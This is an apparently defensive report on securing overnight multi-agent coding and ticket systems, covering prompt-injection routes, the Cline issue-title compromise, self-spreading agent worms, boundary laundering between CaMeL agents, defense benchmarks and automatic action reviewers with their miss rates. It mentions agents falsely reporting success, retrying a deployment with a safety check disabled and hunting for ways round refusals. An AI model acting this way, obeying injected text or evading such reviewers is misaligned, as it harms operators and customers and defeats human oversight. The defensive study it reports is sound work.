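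An orchestrator can still be an agent under this principle. Cursor's planners must explore the code before creating tasks, and they could do so in a sandbox. The harness in Managed Agents works this way, since it sends Claude's commands elsewhere and gets back only text. When a job such as scanning a network needs special privileges, Pasquini and colleagues put the tool that needs them in a separate worker and let the model set only a few options.

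Symphony partly meets the principle. Its orchestrator is an ordinary program, but it runs the hook scripts in `WORKFLOW.md` itself instead of having a worker run them. Anyone who deploys it should keep those scripts short or move their work into the workers' sandboxes.

This design is less strict than others in two ways. The orchestrator holds the keys and makes calls on the worker's behalf, so an attacker who took it over would find them, whereas in Managed Agents the harness never receives them. Pasquini and colleagues also consider containers a practical and secure choice for workers, while Marchand and colleagues call plain Docker insufficient. The Pasquini design would work just as well with microVMs, and an operator who leaves workers alone overnight has good reason to use them, given how quickly models mastered the container tasks.

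## Handling malicious instructions in tickets, files and messages

A worker agent with narrow permissions and a good sandbox can still follow malicious instructions and use the access it has on an attacker's behalf, for example to send finance a false account number. In a multi-agent system, another agent may also read the instructions and pass them on to the worker.

### What the invoice worker reads

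Hostile text can arrive through nearly everything that enters the worker's prompt:

- **The ticket.** It may include a customer's complaint that finance pasted in.
- **Repository files.** A code comment or a library's documentation can contain instructions. Files that tell agents how to behave are the most sensitive, because a harness may load them at the start of every run.
- **Web pages.** The worker looks up an error message and opens a forum thread where anyone can post.
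- **Tool descriptions.** An MCP server describes its tools to the model before the worker has called any of them. Jing and colleagues point out that these descriptions can change which tool the model chooses.
- **Tool results.** A customer who can edit the name on an account controls part of a database record, and perhaps part of a log line.
- **Messages from other agents.** A second worker may quote or summarize any of the above.

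An attacker doesn't need to know who will read the malicious instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that someone can plant the same instructions on many pages and wait until a well-meaning user asks an agent to fetch one. If the queue accepts tickets from the public, the attacker can submit the instructions directly instead of waiting.

### How an issue title exposed Cline's release token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a GitHub workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and sorted each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could therefore write an issue title that tricked Claude into running the attacker's code.

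The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change code or publish anything. However, it shared a file cache with the nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who got code to run while Claude sorted issues could tamper with that cache, and the release workflow would then run the attacker's files with access to those credentials.

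The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on February 9. It then removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. The management page Cline checked showed no active tokens. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline doesn't say who took the token. Khan, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says the tests for the report ran on a copy of Cline's repository.

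Cline considers the effect on users low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else in the package. But those users now had an agent with broad access to their machines, and all 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw had succeeded. Whoever held the token could also have published something much more harmful.

Cline has removed the AI workflow and says any future one will be read-only, with no shell. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and npm publishing no longer relies on long-lived tokens. Staff must also test that old credentials have stopped working. None of these fixes depends on a model recognizing a hostile issue. Nobody had given the issue-sorting agent access to releases, so a list of its permissions would not have shown the risk.

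### From a sub-agent's report to the orchestrator

According to *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) was the first paper to demonstrate malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. The infected systems running GPT-4o took harmful actions, such as leaking data, more than 80% of the time.

An attack can also reach other agents without copying itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide what to do next. In the paper's basic experiment, a user asks the system to show a file that contains a fake error message. The sub-agent that opens the file includes the message in its report. The orchestrator then tries to fix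 the apparent error by having another sub-agent run the attacker's code.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran each variant ten times. The systems ran code from a malicious web page in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The rate for individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. Three older injection templates worked in at most 1% of trials.

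The models' refusals did little to prevent these attacks. GPT-4o never ran the harmful script when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the script. The file agent then wrote one with a comment warning against running it, and the code executor ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator.

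These models are now old, and newer ones resist known attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each model against 949 attacks, with AgentDojo's tools divided among sub-agents under an orchestrator. With no added defense, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The test used AgentDojo's attacks rather than Triedman's, so it isn't a repeat of the 2025 experiment, but the 2025 percentages are probably far too high for the best current models. The weakness in the design remains, because an orchestrator still has to act on reports it can't verify.

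### Instructions that survive a restart

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw and tests it on an isolated network. OpenClaw loads several text files into the model's prompt at every start, and the agent can edit those files. If an attacker persuades the agent to add a few lines, OpenClaw loads them at each restart with the same authority as the owner's instructions. The added lines can also tell the agent to pass them on.

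Zhang and colleagues tested the attack by three routes (web page, add-on skill and direct message), with three kinds of harmful action and five models. They ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts. In all 90 further trials, the stored text survived five restarts.

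None of the five models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the test channels lacked the ordinary traffic and human observers of a real one. The rates might therefore be lower elsewhere. The comparison of defenses, made with four of the models, is more useful to an operator:

| Defense | Agent stored the text | Agent carried out the harmful action | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
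| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell restricted or switched off | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Tools confined to a temporary sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell stopped the damage in these tests but not the spread, so an attack that needs no shell would still have worked. The sandbox stopped everything because the edited files were discarded with it. Zhang and colleagues also tried written rules, the strictest of which forbade the agent to change its own files on instructions from a message, web page or skill. The rules reduced the rate of fully successful attacks only from 65% to 37%. Often the model read the rule and the planted text in the same file and followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

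Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files published on GitHub that were backups or active deployments, and none had the sandbox switched on. Published files may not be typical, but even a protection that works perfectly probably goes unused in many places if it is off by default.

A ticket queue gets much of this protection if every worker starts from clean files in a new sandbox. The queue is still exposed to a planted edit to `WORKFLOW.md` or a similar file if the edit passes review, because a coding worker's changes are supposed to leave the sandbox.

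### Resistant models and detection filters

Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive as data. Operators can add a filter, usually a small classifier or another language model, that removes suspicious text before the worker reads it. Both defenses depend on a model detecting the attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models, first with AgentDojo's standard attack text and then with text adapted by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This attacker had six rounds to improve the text against each target and was told only how often each version succeeded. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini across AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. Spotlighting marks untrusted text in the prompt, the next three defenses are filters, and the last four restrict what the agent can do.

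| Defense | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| Spotlighting | 52% | 47% | 60% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| ProtectAI | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| Progent | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| DRIFT | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| CaMeL | 0% | Under 1% | 26% |
| ROPE | 6% | 4% | 60% |

PIGuard appears to block attacks perfectly, but only until the attacker adapts. It also removes harmless text that the agent needs, so the agent finishes far fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness to adapted attacks when they moved their attack to Hermes Agent, a framework that scans new skills for dangerous patterns. The scanner blocked the original versions every time but passed every rewritten one.

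Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In these cases, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. An attacker's text in a to-do list can look like another item, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Tickets often leave the choice of action open in the same way, particularly when they refer the worker to an attachment.

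Better models reduce attack success more than filters do. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, the standard attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the adaptive one in 1.8%. DRIFT reduced the adaptive rate only to 1.5%, while task completion fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. One could reasonably conclude that a resistant model is the better choice, since it requires no extra setup and doesn't limit which tasks the worker can do.

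However, an attacker with six rounds and so little feedback is weak. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers with full knowledge of the defense and much more computing power raised attack success back above 90% against many published defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, citing a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. An operator can use a resistant model and a filter to stop common attacks cheaply, but shouldn't give the worker any access that could cause intolerable harm if both failed.

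### Plans that untrusted text can't change

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defenses rely on current language models. They recommend designs that limit which tasks an agent can do.

One such limit is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. DRIFT restricts tool calls to a path derived from the user's request. But it also uses a model to judge whether new instructions conflict with the task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. This may be why its attack rate in the table doubled when the attacker adapted.

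Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern, from 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only trusted instructions and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines this pattern with a fixed plan and a record of where each piece of data came from. Suppose finance asks which customers make the invoice job fail and wants a summary by email:

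1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the error log, extracts customer numbers, looks up those records, summarizes them and emails finance.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the log in a variable. The privileged model never reads its contents.
3. When the program needs to understand text, it passes the variable to the quarantined model, which returns data.
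4. The interpreter tracks which values depend on which sources. Before a tool call it can enforce a policy, for example that customer data may go only to people entitled to read it.

A malicious line in the log could corrupt the summary or change which records the program looks up. It couldn't make the program email an outside address, because the program has no step that does this. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's branches the program takes.

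This design works badly for the repair itself, because nobody can plan a fix before reading the error. Most of the failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests failed because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step that its program didn't include.

A planner can get around the problem by writing a very flexible program, but this removes the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests in which the user told a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded. A ticket containing the instruction "do what the attachment says" can lead the planner to write the same kind of program. The protection also assumes that the request is trusted, and that assumption fails when a ticket includes a pasted complaint.

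CaMeL also depends heavily on its policies, because a fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data inside it, such as the account number on a payment. In one category of tests in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 injections succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Another system, Randori, achieved near-perfect security in the same tests with no loss of completed tasks, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

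CaMeL was the most effective defense in Ma and colleagues' comparison. No attack on banking or Slack tasks succeeded on any of the five models, and the success rate on travel tasks was at most about 5%. Some of those successes may not be real attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes one earlier CaMeL failure to the benchmark's scoring, which counted quoting a hotel review word for word as obeying it. But CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters, because the model has to write long programs.

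ROPE concentrates on tracking where values came from. It allows a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, only if the value traces back to the user. Ma and colleagues also tried several defenses on more open-ended tasks, including a set on GitHub that resembles a coding queue. Again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | GitHub tasks completed | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 43% |
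| PIGuard | 30% | 12% |
| Progent | 15% | 3% |
| DRIFT | 35% | 2% |
| ROPE | 60% | 0% |

Progent's result contrasts sharply with that of Shi and colleagues, who reported almost no lost tasks. Tool rules that suit short, predictable tasks may block much of the work on open-ended ones. ROPE performs best here, but some of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE, so the result needs an outside check. Operators would also have to loosen ROPE's rule for some tickets, such as one that requires a worker to refund the account named in a customer's email, because the requester didn't supply that account.

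### When one protected agent instructs another

Using CaMeL for every agent doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, one that queries a database and one that sends notifications. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

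The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handled the planted text as data, and their programs were the same with or without it. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted text as trusted and added the outside email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

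They also prove that the problem can arise in any system of two or more such agents where some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to use one tool's result in its next call. If the agent with that tool has a sub-agent, some request will make it put the result into the sub-agent's instruction. If it has only a parent, some request will make the parent call it twice and put the first answer into the second instruction. In both cases, untrusted text helps determine an agent's plan. The proof doesn't show that such requests are common. In the experiments, attacks on systems of individually protected agents succeeded in 0.2% of cases on average, and every success was a case of boundary laundering.

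Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a sub-agent into a message and a set of named variables:

query_agent(message, variables)

The sub-agent's privileged model reads only the message, but its program can fetch the variables later, as data. The interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on a tool result, so the orchestrator in the example could tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" but couldn't include the content itself in the message.

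| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Current models already resist nearly all of these fixed attacks, so CaMeL can add almost no protection against them. The case for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks that are better worded.

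Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task success on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four sub-agents. Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more of what can happen. However, all these agents ran without security policies, so the figures exclude the part of CaMeL that hurt performance so much in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

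Some of the failures would be hard to notice overnight. When a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a nearby machine or period. The parent's program, written in advance, continued as if it had received the requested data.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter, like CaMeL's, can miss a value's dependence on untrusted data when that data affects the value only by determining which branch the program takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, whose features make it difficult to prove where information can flow.

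### Reports that ordinary code can check

Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, each with a single parent. It doesn't cover workers that leave tickets for one another, because they communicate through shared state, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work. An operator can also limit what a worker can return. In GitHub's agentic workflows, for example, workers return only structured outputs, and separate code checks and applies them.

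Cline's issue sorter would suit this design. It would read an issue and return a label from a fixed list, with no shell or write access. Ordinary code would apply the label and reject any other output. A hostile issue might still get the wrong label, but it couldn't run a command or tamper with a cache.

The design could also close the route that Triedman and colleagues used. If a sub-agent could report only "done", "failed" or "blocked", its fake error message would never reach the orchestrator. Real error messages would not reach it either, and Triedman and colleagues point out that much of these systems' value comes from adapting when something goes wrong. An orchestrator that receives only "failed" can do little except retry or ask for help. A misled sub-agent could still report the wrong status.

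Structured messages protect against malicious instructions only to the extent that code can check their contents. In one run that Peters-Gill and colleagues publish in full, the model fills in a form with a true-or-false field for whether it has enough information and a text field for its answer. Code can ensure that the first field contains only true or false, but the text field can contain anything, including instructions to the next agent.

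A code change is mostly free text in this sense. For the invoice ticket, a checking program could reject edits to `WORKFLOW.md`, limit which files the worker may change and run the tests. It couldn't reliably determine whether a new line in the billing code fixes the job or redirects a payment. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested structured outputs of this kind, so their results don't show how many tasks would fail because of the design.

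Tickets that workers write can also carry malicious instructions. Symphony's orchestrator schedules tickets from fixed fields, but the next worker reads the description as its task. If the invoice worker copies part of the customer's complaint into the description of a follow-up ticket, the next worker may follow instructions the customer wrote.

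## Deciding which actions need approval when no one is present

Ordinary code can check which files the invoice worker has changed, but it can't judge whether the new billing code should go live. A person could, but nobody is available at night. If the worker requests permission to merge at 22:40 and the engineers arrive at 9:00, it takes up one of the company's ten slots while it waits more than ten hours. Under Symphony's specification, the run would fail instead of waiting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem for individual developers, who can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every file edit and shell command.

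If the operator removes the approval requests, the worker will run all night. But each request was also a check, and without it the worker can merge a harmful change. The operator therefore has to choose which few actions should wait for a person and what should happen to the rest.

### Reversibility and reach

Which actions need approval depends mainly on whether anyone can undo them and how many people or systems they affect. Muruaga's blast-radius scores give these two properties most of the weight. Anthropic used a similar scale to grade harm in real coding sessions. It gave 0 to a fully reversible action in the local workspace (such as overwriting a scratch file), 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company (such as leaking all its source code).

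The invoice worker's possible actions might sort like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What it affects | Reasonable treatment overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing its own branch | Yes, from the version history | One ticket | Allow |
| Querying customer records | The query changes nothing, but nobody can recall data that has left the company | The customers in the result | Allow small queries, review bulk exports |
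| Merging into the main branch | Partly: a later commit restores the code but can't recall invoices already sent | Everyone who depends on the code | Hold for a person |
| Emailing customers | No | Everyone on the list | Hold for a person |
| Deleting a table | Only with a working backup | Every program and person that uses the data | Forbid, or hold for a person |

Whether an action needs approval often depends on more than which tool it uses. A hard reset in Git does no harm in a clean directory but destroys any uncommitted work. Pushing code to a private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore gets the repository's current status before a command that could discard work, and checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Similarly, the worker uses the same email tool to write to finance and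 to five thousand customers.

### Why a line in the prompt is not a gate

If the worker's prompt includes an instruction to ask before merging, the model reads it together with everything else in the prompt, including the customer's complaint, and may give it too little weight. More than a third of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw succeeded despite written rules of this kind. An agent can also ignore such an instruction without an attacker, as when one of Anthropic's agents retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off.

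Muruaga contrasts such a line with a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that every request has to pass through. The model can only request a merge. The component checks for a valid approval of that particular merge and blocks the merge if there is none, whatever the model has read or concluded.

A software control is not enough, however, if the agent can change it. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what Microsoft learned from Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. They warn that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". Symphony's "Human Review" status has this weakness, so the code host has to enforce approval with a rule that the worker's credentials don't allow it to change.

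### Rules, refusals and held actions

The operator can make many decisions before the run starts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Similar rules can let a worker run the test suite or a code formatter without asking anyone.

Rules that let agents run commands without approval protect the company only if they are narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) recommends allowing a specific command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than every command that begins with `python`, since a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an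 interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. *Auto-review* reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed all Python commands, and that one settings file permanently allowed starting another Codex agent with its restrictions off.

The harness can refuse any action that no rule allows and let the worker continue. A worker that can't email customers might leave a draft in the ticket, which is probably what the company wanted. But a persistent agent may also look for a way around the refusal. Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent not to do this, but the agent may ignore a prompt instruction, so their harnesses also count refusals and stop the agent when there are too many.

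Holding an action for later review works best at the end of a task. The invoice worker can finish its fix, submit it and free its slot, and an engineer can merge it in the morning. If the worker needs approval for a database query halfway through, the rest of the task has to wait, and the system must save the run and resume it after the decision.

By morning the action may also no longer be right, for example because a customer on the mailing list has closed their account. An approval should therefore cover only the action that the person saw. Codex, for example, lets a user approve one retry of a recently refused action, but it must be the exact same action in the same context, and the automatic reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again. Codex records only the ten most recent refusals per conversation, so a company that wants a full list in the morning has to keep its own.

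### How automatic reviewers work

A second program can also review actions during the run and decide whether to allow them. Claude Code's auto mode skips this review for tools that only read or search and for actions that match the user's narrow rules. It also skips review for edits inside the project directory, because people can review those later through version control. It ignores user rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

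Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model that either allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the starting of sub-agents. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier works in two stages:

1. The model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness carries it out.
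2. If it blocks the action, the same model considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This way the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made up its name.

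Anthropic varied how much information the classifier received. The classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorized, when it could also read explanations and tool results. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

An agent working from a ticket queue loses part of this protection because the ticket takes the place of the user's message. If finance pastes a customer's complaint into a ticket, the classifier may treat the customer's words as authorization. The company also has to give the classifier a list of the systems it owns, because auto mode trusts only the current repository by default.

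Under Codex auto-review, the agent can do anything the sandbox and tool policy allow without review. A separate Codex agent reviews requests to go further, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted directories. This reviewer sees more than Claude Code's, including tool outputs, and can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. That gives it more context but also exposes it to more hostile text.

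| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Read-only tools, narrow user rules and edits in the project | Anything the sandbox and tool policy already allow |
| What the reviewer sees | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way, or stops and asks |
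| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit, with nobody present | The harness ends the process | The harness aborts the turn |

Neither limit stops the work permanently if an orchestrator restarts it. Symphony gives an unfinished ticket another turn or run, and Codex counts refusals separately for each turn, so the count restarts from zero.

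A Symphony operator may also have no reviewer without realizing it. Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person, and there are no such requests when the approval policy is "never". OpenAI's sample workflow for Symphony uses that setting, so an operator who copies the sample gets the sandbox but not the reviewer.

Auto mode also checks sub-agents when they report back. The classifier reads the sub-agent's full history of actions, but if it finds something suspicious, it only adds a warning to the report. The parent agent still receives the results and decides what to do with them.

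### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This makes sense for a developer who hates interruptions. It is less obviously right for a company that runs agents overnight, because a false alarm usually only means another attempt, while a dangerous action that gets through may do damage for hours before anyone notices.

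Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the run. If a worker took 200 harmless actions and the errors were independent, its chance of finishing would be 0.996^200, or about 45%. Letting the worker continue after a refusal avoids this.

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Tickets are often just as vague, so writing them precisely should help the reviewer as well as the worker.

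OpenAI's published results come from a reviewer running GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. In synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when deletion and tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. These tests differ too much from Anthropic's to show which reviewer is better.

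Both companies tested their own products, and both warn that the reviewers miss some dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because file edits skip review.

Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous actions than an automated check. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding them as a second check would have changed little. However, an engineer reviewing one merge on a live billing system will probably look more carefully than the testers did.

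Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so some of this gap may reflect different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

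### How many decisions people can make

Suppose each of the company's ten workers takes 200 actions a day. If 2% of them wait for a person, that makes

10 × 200 × 0.02 = 40 decisions a day

and if 20% wait,

10 × 200 × 0.20 = 400 decisions a day.

An engineer who spends one minute on each approval request can review 40 of them in 40 minutes, before starting other work. Reviewing 400 would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is nearly a full-time job, and a minute is hardly enough to judge a change to billing code.

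The engineer's decisions would probably get worse too. The testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after they had seen fifty prompts, and an engineer making 400 decisions a day would pass that point early. This is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

People also respond to approval requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues report the same pattern at OpenAI, where frustrated users switch to full access. A system that requires approval too often can therefore leave a company with less protection than one that requires it only for a few serious actions.

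Automatic review can greatly reduce the number of approval requests that reach a person. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At the same rates, the invoice company's 2,000 daily actions would produce 144 reviews and one or two refusals a day, and about three questions for a person every five days. The company could then spend most of its 40 daily decisions on merges and customer emails, which it may want a person to see even when the reviewer approves them.

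Refusals are more common in some settings. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions included a refusal at one customer, which also uses auto mode for unattended jobs such as compiling daily notes. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the count doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

### Microsoft's case for fewer approvals

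After a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production, Mehta and Agarwal argue that human review suits irreversible, high-consequence actions but should not be the general method. If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system, and the agent has only changed the interface. Microsoft restricts the agent's permissions, uses short-lived credentials and puts approval gates in front of changes, but Mehta and Agarwal think the main design problem is making many more actions safe enough to run without approval.

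One approach is to assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either through its own error or because a poisoned log line misleads it, and to limit the damage a wrong action can do rather than try to predict the agent's behavior. For example, if a worker agent is handling a ticket about a failing invoice job, the company could replace its general database access with a tool that returns only the records that make the job fail. The worker could then run that query all night without approval, because even if misled, it couldn't use the tool to export the whole customer table.

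OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex. If too many harmless actions need review, the operator should adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a scratch directory, before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes for Azure SRE Agent, a review mode in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and an autonomous mode in which the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure. The mode doesn't affect what the agent can access, because permissions are a separate control, and an action on Azure infrastructure has to satisfy both. The system enforces approval only for these infrastructure operations, so other consequential actions, such as emailing customers, may run without it.

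The argument is persuasive for actions that are easy to contain, but the operator still has to decide which actions are irreversible. Actions that look minor individually can also add up to an incident, such as five thousand mistaken emails to customers. Muruaga's budget addresses this by limiting the number of irreversible effects in a session, and the agent can't raise that limit.

### What companies allow in practice

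In a survey reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% of organizations said that AI now decides and acts in cases where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The survey, from the security company Illumio, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*.

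The 70% could include companies that have stopped requiring approval for only one kind of routine action, so it doesn't mean that most organizations let agents act freely. Far fewer respondents were comfortable with AI taking serious actions unsupervised, such as deploying code changes (29%) or granting or revoking access (26%). Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access.

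The audit figure is more worrying for unattended work, because a company that lets workers act first and reviews the results in the morning needs a complete record of what they did. Many companies probably overestimate what they could reconstruct, since 84% said they had visibility into how AI uses data and systems when the survey asked in general terms. In another survey, covered in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 46% of organizations couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

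Companies also seem to know that their approval arrangements are weak. In a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% reported a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

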